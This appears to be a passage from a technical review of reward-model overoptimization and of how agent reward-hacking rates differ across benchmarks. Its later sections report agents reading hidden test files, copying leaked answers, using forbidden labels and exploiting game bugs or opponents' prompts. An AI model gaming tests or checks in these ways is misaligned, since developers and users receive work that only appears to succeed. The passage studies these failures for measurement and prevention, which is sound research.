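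Doubling the reward for a correct answer would raise the first probability to 99.6% and leave the last unchanged. Developers can't fix the imbalance by subtracting the KL penalty from the reward before group normalization, because doing so changes the group's mean and standard deviation. Yao and colleagues report that training collapsed when they tried it.

### Curves that end before the peak

A study can miss overoptimization by stopping too early. Suppose a best-of-n curve follows the 2022 formula and peaks at d = 3.5, or 12.25 nats. Reaching the peak takes about 570,000 samples per prompt. The table shows how the same curve would look if a study stopped at various values of n.

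| Largest n | KL distance | Share of the peak gold gain reached |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3.2 nats | 76% |
| 256 | 4.5 nats | 85% |
| 12,500 | 8.4 nats | 97% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | 99% |
| 570,000 | 12.25 nats | 100% |

All but the last of these limits come from published studies, and the gold score would not fall within any of those. A study that stopped at n = 12,500 could accurately report observing no overoptimization, and readers could wrongly conclude that the proxy was safe to optimize further.

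Extending the range of n takes a lot of computing time. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. At the same rate, reaching the hypothetical peak would take about 32,000 hours. n would have to reach about 250 million for the gold gain to fall even 5% below its maximum.

The shape of a rising curve still gives some information about where it might peak. At n = 12,500, the slope in this example has fallen to 17% of its initial value, so a fitted curve could indicate a peak not far beyond the data. This estimate depends on the formula holding outside the measured range.

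Comparisons within a study are safer. With noisy labels, Coste and colleagues found that an ensemble using the plain average overoptimized within 8.4 nats, while the two cautious ensembles did not. Cautious pooling therefore at least delayed the peak, but testing whether it eliminated the peak would require larger n. The best-of-n results of Eisenstein and colleagues stop at 64 samples or fewer and cover less than half of that KL range.

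### KL as a measure of effort

Gao and colleagues warn against comparing methods by KL. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further in KL from the reference policy than best-of-n does. They suggest this is because best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy that the previous step produced.

If proxy scores for a prompt are normally distributed, raising their mean by g standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least g²/2 nats from the initial policy. Best-of-100 sampling raises the mean by about 2.5 standard deviations, which requires at least 3.1 nats. The best-of-n formula gives 3.6 nats, which is close to that minimum. If a reinforcement learning run needs 30 nats for the same gain, most of that divergence comes from changes that did not raise the proxy.

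The optimizer's settings affect this waste. PPO's small update steps also slow the growth of KL from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues do not know why this indirect effect seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

A small KL distance from the reference policy does not guarantee safety either. Wahi points out that it can be enough to concentrate probability on an exploit that the reference policy already produces fairly often. In one production system Wahi describes, a revised prompt used a judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its precision at identifying defects did not change. Even a one-line instruction can change behavior substantially, so the length of a prompt edit is a poor substitute for KL.

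Plotting gold reward against proxy reward avoids some of these problems. Both methods raise proxy reward, and changes to the policy that don't affect proxy reward don't shift its position on the axis. In the 2022 experiment, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward than against KL. At first, reinforcement learning still needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward as best-of-n, but it later peaked at a higher gold reward.

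Proxy score works best as a measure of optimization within a study that uses one proxy. Across studies, its units are arbitrary because they depend on the reward model, and two proxies can assign the same score to responses of very different quality. When the reward is bounded, as with a test pass rate, further training hardly raises the score of a policy that already passes nearly every test, even if its behavior keeps changing.

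### Chi-squared divergence

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalizing chi-squared divergence instead of KL. For single responses, it is

χ² = mean of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over the optimized policy's responses, minus 1

Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy, while KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. A response that has become e¹⁴ times as probable contributes 14 to the KL average but about 1.2 million to the chi-squared one. A chi-squared penalty is therefore much harsher on responses that the reference policy would almost never write.

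Chi-squared divergence also comes with a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the reference policy's responses, and measure both gains in standard deviations of those responses. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

If the right side is positive, the true reward must have risen. This guarantee is lost if χ² grows too quickly, no matter how much the optimizer increases the proxy reward.

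Best-of-n shows how far the guarantee extends. The density behind the usual KL formula gives χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. With a normally distributed proxy and a correlation of 0.9, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.11 standard deviations for best-of-50 but does not guarantee any gain for best-of-64. This is a worst-case bound, so best-of-64 may still improve quality considerably. Liu and colleagues call the worst-case guarantee weak and derive a tighter bound, but it reaches zero at exactly the same point.

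Policies at the same KL distance can differ greatly in chi-squared (χ²) divergence. Best-of-64 sampling has a KL distance of 3.2 nats and a χ² of 31. With a normally distributed proxy, the ideal KL-penalized policy at that distance has a χ² of about 570, because it gives more weight to the most extreme responses.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' language model experiment, the reference policy had a true reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the median true reward over five random seeds was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared. The difference of 0.13 is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27, so the evidence that chi-squared scores higher is weak. The chi-squared runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Laidlaw and colleagues also plot their results against λ divided by the proxy's standard deviation,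 so that the coefficient doesn't depend on the proxy's units.

Chi-squared divergence is impractical for measuring large distances because a few enormous ratios dominate the average. If log-ratios are normally distributed and the KL distance is 10 nats, an estimate from 1,000 responses would have a standard error about 700 times the true value.

What a penalty compares matters more for agents that act over many steps. A standard KL penalty compares the actions two policies choose in each situation, but small differences in action can add up and lead to very different situations. In a simulation of insulin treatment, policies with similar action probabilities produced very different glucose levels. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. The two comparisons are equivalent for a single response to a prompt.

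### Heavy-tailed errors

Limiting KL distance limits the average proxy reward only if extreme rewards are rare enough. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as that value grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies proxies that equal true quality plus an error, and proves that if the proxy is heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL distance.

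The policy in this construction behaves almost exactly like the reference policy but is slightly more likely to produce a response with an enormous reward. Suppose that under the reference policy, the chance of a reward above t is 1/t², so a reward above 1 million has a probability of one in a trillion. Raising this probability to one in 100,000 adds at least about 10 to the mean reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats from the reference policy. With a normally distributed reward, raising the mean by 10 standard deviations requires a KL divergence of 50 nats.

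If the proxy's error has a heavy tail and true quality has a light tail, a policy can earn a huge proxy reward at a small KL distance from the reference policy and still be hardly better than it. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. A small KL distance would then be no evidence that a policy had avoided exploiting the proxy's errors. If error and quality are instead independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty far enough raises quality to any desired level.

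The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested do not seem to have heavy tails. They scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the scores were approximately normal. Scores for random token sequences were approximately normal for a smaller reward model and ambiguous for the larger one. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by less than 0.03, a very small gain for that much divergence.

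These tests cover two models and measure the total reward, which is only indirect evidence about the error. The theorem also proves that a bad policy exists, but doesn't show that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues consider a bad result likely when the error is heavy-tailed and a developer caps KL or steers it to a target, because making rare exploits more extreme then raises the reward without increasing KL. A bounded reward prevents this failure.

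### Training without a KL penalty

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some recent work on reasoning models drops the KL penalty, on the grounds that it is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. Without the penalty, the objective no longer determines how far the trained policy ends up from the starting model. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, every policy that always answers correctly scores the same, whatever its distance from the starting model.

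Among policies with a perfect score, a very small KL penalty would favor the reference policy restricted to its correct responses. If the reference policy is correct 10% of the time, the restricted policy is 2.3 nats away from it. A policy that always repeats one correct response, with a reference probability of one in a million, also scores perfectly but is 13.8 nats away. Without the penalty, the optimizer, random seed and stopping point determine where a run ends up, so a reported λ of zero doesn't show how far the policy moved.

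## What stands in for true quality

No study observes true quality directly, so the gold score always comes from a substitute with errors of its own. The proxy's total error therefore has two parts:

proxy − true quality = (proxy − gold) + (gold − true quality)

An overoptimization curve shows what happens when a policy exploits differences between the proxy and the gold standard. If the policy exploits an error they share, both scores rise, so the curve doesn't reveal the error. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their 2022 experiment.

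### Five gold standards

| Gold standard | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger reward model that labeled the proxy's training pairs | The proxy's departures from those labels | Flaws in the labeling model, which the proxy learns as if they were quality |
| Reward model trained on separate human labels | Quirks of one sample of preferences | Biases common to the annotators, and errors from shared pretraining |
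| Prompted language model judge | Errors specific to the preference data | Weaknesses that language models share |
| Human raters | Flaws that a reader notices | Flaws that a reader overlooks |
| Program that checks the answer | Wrong answers, however well written | Everything outside the check |

Using a reward model to label the proxy's training data is cheap and perfectly consistent. It also defines error exactly, since the proxy is wrong whenever it disagrees with the labeling model. But if the labeling model overrates long answers, the proxy learns to overrate them too, and a policy that pads its answers scores higher under both models.

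Eisenstein and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on non-overlapping sets of human preference labels, optimized a policy against one, and measured it with the other. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues think this gap may understate reward hacking, because both reward models were built from the same pretraining data.

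A prompted judge need not have seen the preference data. Its verdict still depends on how it interprets and applies its instructions, as Wahi points out. It may also be closely related to the proxy model. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), GPT-5-mini supplies the proxy reward and GPT-5 provides most of the other measurements, but GPT-5-mini also scores the parts of the true reward that need to be directly comparable with the proxy. The paper defines hacking as behavior that raises proxy reward and lowers true reward, so behavior that exploits an error shared by both judges would not count as hacking.

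Human raters are expensive. A win rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 judgments, and a curve needs that many for every point. Raters also make mistakes, which pull win rates toward 50%. If they pick the worse response a quarter of the time, a policy that is better on 90% of prompts has a measured win rate of only 70%. Some mistakes are systematic. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Researchers dispute how often language models similarly learn to mislead their raters.

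A program that compares a final answer with the correct one shares no pretraining with a reward model, and fluent prose doesn't affect its scores. The program works only where answers are checkable, and it passes a correct number that follows from bad reasoning. It also needs a policy that sometimes succeeds. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tried a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a set of programming problems. It solved none of them, so every response had the same gold score. When developers train against the program, it becomes the proxy, and the study needs another gold standard.

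### How noisy the labels are

In the synthetic setup, researchers decide how consistent the simulated annotator is. Gao and colleagues chose noiseless labels after trying random sampling and getting noisier results. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels in some runs and 35% in an extra test. They did this to imitate human annotators, who agree with each other on roughly 60–75% of pairs.

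A flip rate is different from a disagreement rate. Two annotators who each err independently on 25% of pairs agree on 62.5% (0.75² + 0.25²), which is near the bottom of the range of human agreement rates. An agreement rate of 75% corresponds to flipping only about 15% of the labels.

Aouad and colleagues sampled labels by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the gold scores. This changed 33.6% of their 300,000 labels, but their data may still be more informative than data with 25% random flips. Under the formula, two responses with gold scores 0.1 points apart get the wrong label 47.5% of the time, while two responses 3 points apart get it only 4.7% of the time. Random flipping mislabels a quarter of both kinds of pair, so the proxy's training data includes many pairs in which a clearly worse response is labeled as better. The Bradley-Terry error rate also depends on the scale of the gold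 scores. Doubling every score would cut the error rate for a pair 0.68 points apart from 34% to 20%.

Whether overoptimization appears in a study can depend on label noise. Coste and colleagues found the decline in gold reward difficult to observe in best-of-n with clean labels, so they used 25% label noise when they reproduced the 2022 best-of-n results. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) follows their setup with 800 prompts and 12,600 responses to each. Hacking sometimes appeared with clean labels, but it was more pronounced with 25% noise and with less training data for the proxy. In some cases, gold reward fell from the start.

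Noise had less effect on the main result of Aouad and colleagues. With or without it, the peak gold gain followed a straight line in √(log M), where M is the number of preference pairs. For their smallest proxy, noise reduced the share of variation explained by the line from 99.2% to 95.1%.

### Pretraining, size and who wrote the responses

Gao and colleagues built the policy, the proxies and the gold model from the GPT-3 series, and Ahmed and colleagues built all three from the OPT family. Other teams mix model families. Coste and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues both pair proxies from Pythia, a series of open models, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback. Aouad and colleagues pair Qwen3 proxies with a Llama-based gold model.

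To measure how shared pretraining affects agreement between reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the same architecture five times on the same corpus with different random seeds, then fine-tuned several reward models from each run. When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its picks 2.21 points above an average summary. Other reward models from the same pretraining run scored them 1.96 points above average, and those from different runs 1.68. A gold model from the proxy's own pretraining run would therefore have counted some of the proxy's errors as quality. Models from separate families may disagree more, because they differ in company, data and architecture rather than only in random seed.

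Researchers usually choose a gold model larger than the proxy because human preferences are presumably too complex for a small network to capture. The gold model is 2 to 2,000 times as large as the proxy in the 2022 experiment, about 18 to 117 times as large in the work of Aouad and colleagues, and about 5 times as large in that of Ahmed and colleagues.

A large gold model is not necessarily accurate. The one used by Eisenstein and colleagues, a T5-XXL model, agreed with human labels on 79.5% of held-out summary pairs, compared with 71.4% for their largest proxies. On dialogue, the gold model agreed with human labels 71.5% of the time and the proxies 69.2%. With a lead of only 2.3 points on dialogue, the gold model could easily be the one that is wrong when it disagrees with a proxy.

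It also matters which model wrote the responses used to train the proxy. In the usual procedure, which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, the fine-tuned starting policy writes both responses in each pair. Reinforcement learning then gradually moves the policy toward text unlike the proxy's training data. When a study uses an existing human preference dataset, this mismatch can be there from the start. Eisenstein and colleagues used dialogue responses written by a 52-billion-parameter model, while their policy was a small version of Google's PaLM 2. A KL penalty keeps such a policy close to its own starting point, which is not the model that wrote the proxy's training responses.

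Gao and colleagues worked out what fresh labels might be worth. Suppose developers divide a reinforcement learning run into k equal stretches of distance and train a new proxy for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances d add up, the gold gain is

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so retraining adds βd log k. With the earlier illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, a second proxy halfway to the old peak would raise the gain there from 5 to about 8.5. This is a prediction from the fitted formula, and they did not test it.

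### Ensembles with a synthetic gold standard

The two ensemble studies from 2023 differ in most of these choices. Coste and colleagues used the synthetic design. A Pythia policy with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the AlpacaFarm model labeled the pairs. They trained five proxies on identical data, so ensemble members differed only in the scoring layer's random starting weights and the order of the examples. Most experiments used proxies with 44 million parameters.

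The ensemble's reward was the mean of its members' five scores, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The minimum and the variance penalty are the cautious methods because they lower the reward when the members disagree.

In best-of-n, the gold score did not decline with either cautious method, but it declined with the mean when the labels were noisy. A likely reason is that all five ensemble members learned from the same randomly flipped labels, so averaging their scores could not cancel the errors.

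In PPO without a KL penalty, the cautious methods reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with λ = 0.01 prevented the decline, even when the run was extended from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. With a single reward model, preventing it required λ = 0.2, which substantially reduced the gold reward. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy optimized their mean, but by only about 20% under the variance penalty.

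The variance penalty helped more in PPO than in best-of-n. With the largest proxies, at 1.3 billion parameters, best-of-n answers chosen by the ensemble's mean score beat those chosen by single models on 72.3% of prompts, and adding the penalty raised this only to 73.8%. In PPO, adding the penalty raised the win rate from 56.2% to 63.1%.

All of these results rest on one gold model, and the sample answers give a reason to doubt it. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained with PPO and the variance penalty names the right one but places it 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. Coste and colleagues cite the cautious methods' answers as strong qualitative results, and they are strong compared with the repetitive text from a single reward model. Still, a gold standard that checked facts might have produced a different curve.

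### Ensembles with human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues used three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, continuing a helpful dialogue, and summarizing news without contradicting the source. They trained the reward models for the first two tasks on human preferences, and those for the news task on human-made examples of whether one text follows from another.

One study pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and fine-tuned each one five times per task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. Their accuracies on held-out data typically varied by less than one percentage point. But when optimization meant picking the best of 64 summaries, two of the largest models from different pretraining runs made the same choice only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two from the same run.

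The 25 models could be grouped into two kinds of ensemble. The five members of a *fine-tune ensemble* share one pretrained model, as in Coste et al. The members of a *pretrain ensemble* each come from a different pretraining run.

Both kinds of ensemble helped in best-of-n. With the largest reward models, the win rate on Reddit summaries was 85.3% for single models, 87.3% for fine-tune ensembles and 90% for pretrain ensembles. On dialogue, with 32 samples, the corresponding win rates were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%. Taking the plain mean of the ensemble's scores was usually best or close to best, and taking the minimum generally did worse than the alternatives.

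Reinforcement learning optimized the policies further and exposed the limits. The table shows the T5-XXL evaluator's scores for dialogue policies trained against the smallest reward models. The ensembles use mean pooling.

| KL coefficient λ | Single reward model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

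With single models, quality was already falling at λ = 0.05, while with the pretrain ensemble it was still improving at that value and fell only at λ = 0.025. Ensembles therefore allowed a weaker penalty but did not remove the need for one. With the two larger reward model sizes, the pretrain ensembles showed no such decline on this evaluator.

The T5-XXL evaluator was trained on the same preferences as the proxies, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used a prompted PaLM 2 model that was not trained on them. It compared each pair of responses eight times in each order, and the majority verdict was used. They ran it only on policies trained with the largest reward models. Its judgments also favored ensembles over single models, but they showed more reward hacking under reinforcement learning, with win rates falling as KL distance grew. The policies were the same, so the difference came from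 the evaluators.

The team then read the outputs and found five habits that the ensembles had failed to prevent:

- In dialogue, about half the answers became lists, compared with 8% of responses in the preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The longest passage that those summaries shared with the post also doubled.
- News summaries became shorter.
- News summaries left out numbers, which makes a factual error less likely.

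Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so pooling their scores could not correct the error. The preference data favored the habits only slightly, if at all. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between good and bad, but that all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

### What could explain the disagreement

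The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Neither reports a decline in best-of-n with cautious pooling, and both report declines in reinforcement learning when the KL penalty was absent or weak. They differ only on whether a small penalty plus an ensemble is enough to prevent a decline. A penalty of λ = 0.01 was enough for Coste and colleagues, while 0.025 was too weak for the smallest reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues. Even these figures do not contradict each other, because the effect of a given λ depends on how spread out the reward model's scores are.

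Neither ensemble diversity nor the range of best-of-n explains why the two studies disagree. The study with the more diverse ensembles reached the more negative conclusion, and Coste and colleagues reached the more positive one despite testing much larger values of n. The difference in reinforcement learning length, 20,000 steps against 3,000, is a weak explanation because the 10,000-step run was stable, although a step may not move both policies equally far.

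The pooling method could matter. Two methods succeeded for Coste and colleagues, the minimum and a variance penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues report no reinforcement learning results for the minimum. They did test the mean minus the standard deviation, which resembles the variance penalty, and its performance also declined on dialogue with the smallest reward models.

The factors that most plausibly explain the difference all changed together between the two studies. One study used machine-made labels, training responses from the policy itself, Pythia models and a gold model that was right by definition. The other used human labels, responses largely from other systems, T5 reward models and two imperfect evaluators. Human labels can systematically favor length or lists, and every ensemble member learns that preference. When the training responses come from other systems, every member has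 to extrapolate in the same region. Either would produce errors that an ensemble cannot remove, and the published results do not show which did.

A direct test would be to replace the human labels with a gold reward model's labels and change nothing else. If the ensembles then stopped failing, the human labels would be the cause. To test the opposite possibility, that the original gold model missed some hacking, researchers could score the policies of Coste and colleagues with a judge that had not labeled their data.

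### A theory of shared errors

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically how an ensemble can help and how it can fail. The proxies are drawn at random from a training procedure, and the policy is optimal for their mean score under a KL penalty. As the ensemble grows, the policy's gold reward approaches that of a policy trained on the procedure's average reward, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n for n members. The average reward equals the gold reward only if the members' errors cancel. If the members share a bias, a larger ensemble converges on the biased policy.

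The penalty λ determines how much a shared bias matters, because the ideal policy reweights each response by e^(r/λ). If every ensemble member overrates a response by 1 point, the error multiplies its weight by about 7 at λ = 0.5 and by about 22,000 at λ = 0.1. Adding more members with the same error would not change this.

The theorem is consistent with the habits that Eisenstein and colleagues found, but it doesn't settle the dispute. It covers the mean but not the minimum or the variance penalty, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no ensemble experiments. Its guarantee is also very loose for small ensembles, because the underlying bound contains a factor that can reach exp(2m/λ)/λ, where m is the largest possible absolute reward. For m = 1 and λ = 0.1, that factor can reach about 5 billion, which makes the bound useless for an ensemble of five.

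### When the gold standard has errors too

Afrin and Shihab prove that shared errors cannot be detected from the judges' scores alone. For any pattern h, such as a bonus for length, adding h to true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. The same scores could therefore mean that long answers are better and the judges rate them correctly, or that long answers are no better and every judge overrates them. Disagreement among the judges is the same in both cases, so only an outside gold standard can distinguish the two.

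An imperfect gold standard can still do this if its errors are unrelated to the proxy's. Suppose true quality, the proxy's error and the gold standard's error are all normally distributed with variance 1. If the three are independent, selecting on the proxy raises the gold score by as much as it raises true quality, on average, and the gold standard's error only makes the measured curve less precise. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the gold score rises 1.5 times as much as true quality, so a third of the reported gain is false.

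Independent noise in the reference used to score a panel of judges distorts estimates of how much the judges' errors overlap. Afrin and Shihab prove that this noise is indistinguishable from an error shared by all the judges. In one of their tests, which used a learned gold model as the reference, a panel of four reward models reduced error only as much as 1.5 independent ones would. Four reward models with fully independent errors would give the same figure if the gold model's error variance were 1.25 times each reward model's.

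As a remedy, they propose measuring the errors against two gold standards and keeping only what the two measurements share. This works if the two gold standards make unrelated mistakes, which is more believable for a program and a reward model than for two reward models. They also estimate that a useful result would need about 100,000 pairs of answers, while their real test, on grade-school math problems, had 80.

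They also compared two learned gold models from different model families on the same responses. The correlation between their rankings was 0.42 on the math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where answers that one model ranked high tended to rank slightly low with the other. Two studies that each used a different one of these gold models could therefore report opposite trends for the same policy on such prompts. Averaging two gold models, as Wang and colleagues did, would hide this conflict unless the study also published the separate scores.

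Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles again on the math problems, using an exact-match program to check the answers. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and at least one answer was correct for 44 of them. The mean score of five reward models selected a correct answer on 12 problems, the minimum score on 13, and the best single reward model, chosen on other problems, on 9. No rule for combining scores was reliably better than the mean. Across all possible panels, five reward models selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than one, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. Only 3% of the small model's answers were correct, so a stronger model could give a different result.

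## Why reward hacking rates in agents differ between benchmarks

Studies of agents, meaning language models that use tools such as a command line over many steps, usually report a hacking rate:

hacking rate = runs in which the agent exploited a flaw / all runs counted

The flaw that an agent exploits might be a readable file of hidden tests, a leaked answer or a weakness in the scoring program. The reported hacking rate depends on how the researchers define an exploit, which runs they include and who judges them, so rates can be hard to compare between benchmarks even though percentages look more comparable than reward scores.

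Two benchmarks tested some of the same models. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto et al., 2026) planted shortcuts in machine learning tasks and used two language models to judge whether each submitted solution was a hack. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) added a mock file system with planted exploits to TextArena, a collection of text games, and used software to record every use of an exploit.

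| Model | Hacking rate, BaitBench | Hacking rate, Hack-Verifiable TextArena |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 19.0% |

Kimi K2.5 hacked less than a third as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on BaitBench but twice as often on TextArena. A conversion factor between the benchmarks couldn't explain this, because it would keep the models in the same order.

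### Three rates from the same 1,000 runs

The ranking of agents can change even when the runs stay the same. Suppose agent A attempts each of 100 coding tasks ten times, and a file of hidden tests has been left readable by mistake. The agent opens the file in 240 of the 1,000 runs. In 90 of those, spread over 45 tasks, it uses the contents in its solution. Of the 400 runs that pass the tests, 60 use the contents.

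Agent B attempts the same tasks and opens the file in 150 runs. It uses the contents in 120 of them, all on the same 20 tasks. It passes 500 runs, including 100 that used the file.

| Definition and denominator | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that opened the file, out of all runs | 24% | 15% |
| Passing runs that used the file, out of all passing runs | 15% | 20% |
| Tasks with at least one run that used the file, out of all tasks | 45% | 20% |

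Agent A looks worse on the first and third measures, and agent B looks worse on the second. The first measure shows how often the agent looks where it should not, the second shows how many of its successes to distrust, and the third shows how many tasks need repair. A reader who has only one of the percentages can't calculate the others.

### What counts as a hack

BaitBench has three kinds of task. In the first, many rows of data come from the same source, such as a device, and the same devices appear in the training data and the public test data. The value to predict is

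y = βᵀx + b + noise

where x contains the features, β the weights that link them to y, and b is an offset for each device that the features do not reveal. An agent can learn the offset by averaging a device's training values, which improves its public score but fails on a hidden test set of new devices. In the second task, the public test rows have near-copies in the training data with identical answers. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so no honest method can reliably exceed 50% accuracy.

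The overall hacking rate was 57.1%, but it was 82.5% on the first task, 72.5% on the second and 16.3% on the third, a coin-flip task. Without the coin-flip task, the overall rate would be 77.5%. Rates varied less across the seven agents: Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%. A different mix of tasks could therefore change the overall rate as much as a different choice of models.

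The reward hacking rate on the coin-flip task is low partly because of how hacking was defined. Agents often read the test labels and used them to choose between candidate models, although their instructions forbade it. But the judges were told to count a run as a hack only if the submitted solution contained an exploit or showed the expected gap between public and hidden scores. Counting any misuse of the labels would have produced a higher rate.

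On BaitBench's device task, the definition of hacking may count a legitimate method as a hack. Averaging by device is sensible if the same devices will appear again, and the basic prompt asked only for the lowest error. Calling it a hack assumes that the user wants predictions for new devices. However, half of all BaitBench runs included an explicit warning against this and similar shortcuts, and the average hacking rate in those runs was still 54%, so an unclear request can't be the whole explanation.

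*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) uses a stricter rule. It takes 89 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and adds a folder containing each task's solution and tests. Any read or write of those files counts as a hack. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. That run counts as a hack under this rule, but would not under a definition that required concealment.

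Reward hacking rates also depend on the type of exploit available. Hack-Verifiable TextArena includes four types. Across 12 models, the average rates were 12.7% for reading a hidden answer, 34.8% for exploiting a bug in the game's code, 17.5% for reading an opponent's instructions and 3.8% for inserting text into an opponent's prompt. GPT-5.4 Mini exploited bugs more often than GLM-5.1 (40% versus 28%) but never read an opponent's instructions, which GLM-5.1 did in 60% of trials. A single average across exploits therefore depends on how much weight the benchmark's designers gave each one.

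### Whether the task has an honest solution

Some benchmarks make honest success impossible. ImpossibleBench gives agents coding tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so any solution that passes must be a hack. Roth and colleagues ran four recent models on it and found hacking rates of 78% to 100%. On EvilGenie, another coding benchmark, the same models hacked at most 2% of the time. The models' ranking also varied by benchmark. GLM-5.2 hacked the most of the four on Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench and the least on ImpossibleBench.

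*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often agents take shortcuts when an honest solution exists. The tasks include cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. In one, the agent must find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 instead found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two steps. The run counted as an exploit even though the answer was correct, because this benchmark scores correctness and hacking separately.

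Across 13 models, the rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with larger datasets and tighter limits but the same exploits available. The typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Every model's hacking rate rose, to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A rate of zero on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model won't hack hard ones.

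Planting an exploit also gives agents an opportunity to cheat that the original task may lack. Roth and colleagues call their Terminal Bench rates a lower bound because their detector catches only the planted exploits, and agents could cheat in other ways. The bound applies to the modified tasks, but not necessarily to the original Terminal Bench, whose tasks have no folder of solutions in plain view.

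### Runs, tasks and attempts

Kimi K2.5's low hacking rate on BaitBench depends on which runs are counted. In 99 of its 178 runs, the agent logged no experiments, so it had little chance to hack the task. Among the other 79 runs, the rate was 46.8%, close to GPT-5.4's 50.0%. The rate across all runs is appropriate for estimating how often a user would receive a hacked solution, and the rate across the 79 runs for studying how the agent behaves once it engages with the task.

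The number of attempts can inflate a rate too. If each attempt has a probability p of a hack and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one hack in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an agent has a 5% chance of hacking on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one hack is 14% in three attempts and 40% in ten. In the main comparison on Hack-Verifiable TextArena, each trial consists of three games in a row and counts as hacked if any of the three was. The average rate of 17.2% is therefore compatible with a rate per game anywhere from 5.7%, if each hacked trial contained one hacked game, to 17.2%, if all three were hacked. Independence is a poor assumption here, because in a separate test with ten games in a row, Roth and colleagues found that a model that had hacked once almost always did so again.

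Small counts also make the ratio between two hacking rates uncertain. Thaman's best-known comparison is between DeepSeek-V3, at 0.6%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, at 13.9%. The models share an architecture and pretraining, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. The study's design implies about 275 observations per model, and its confidence intervals are consistent with roughly 2 hacks by V3 and 38 by R1-Zero. The difference is far too large to be chance, but one more hack by V3 would have reduced the ratio by a third.

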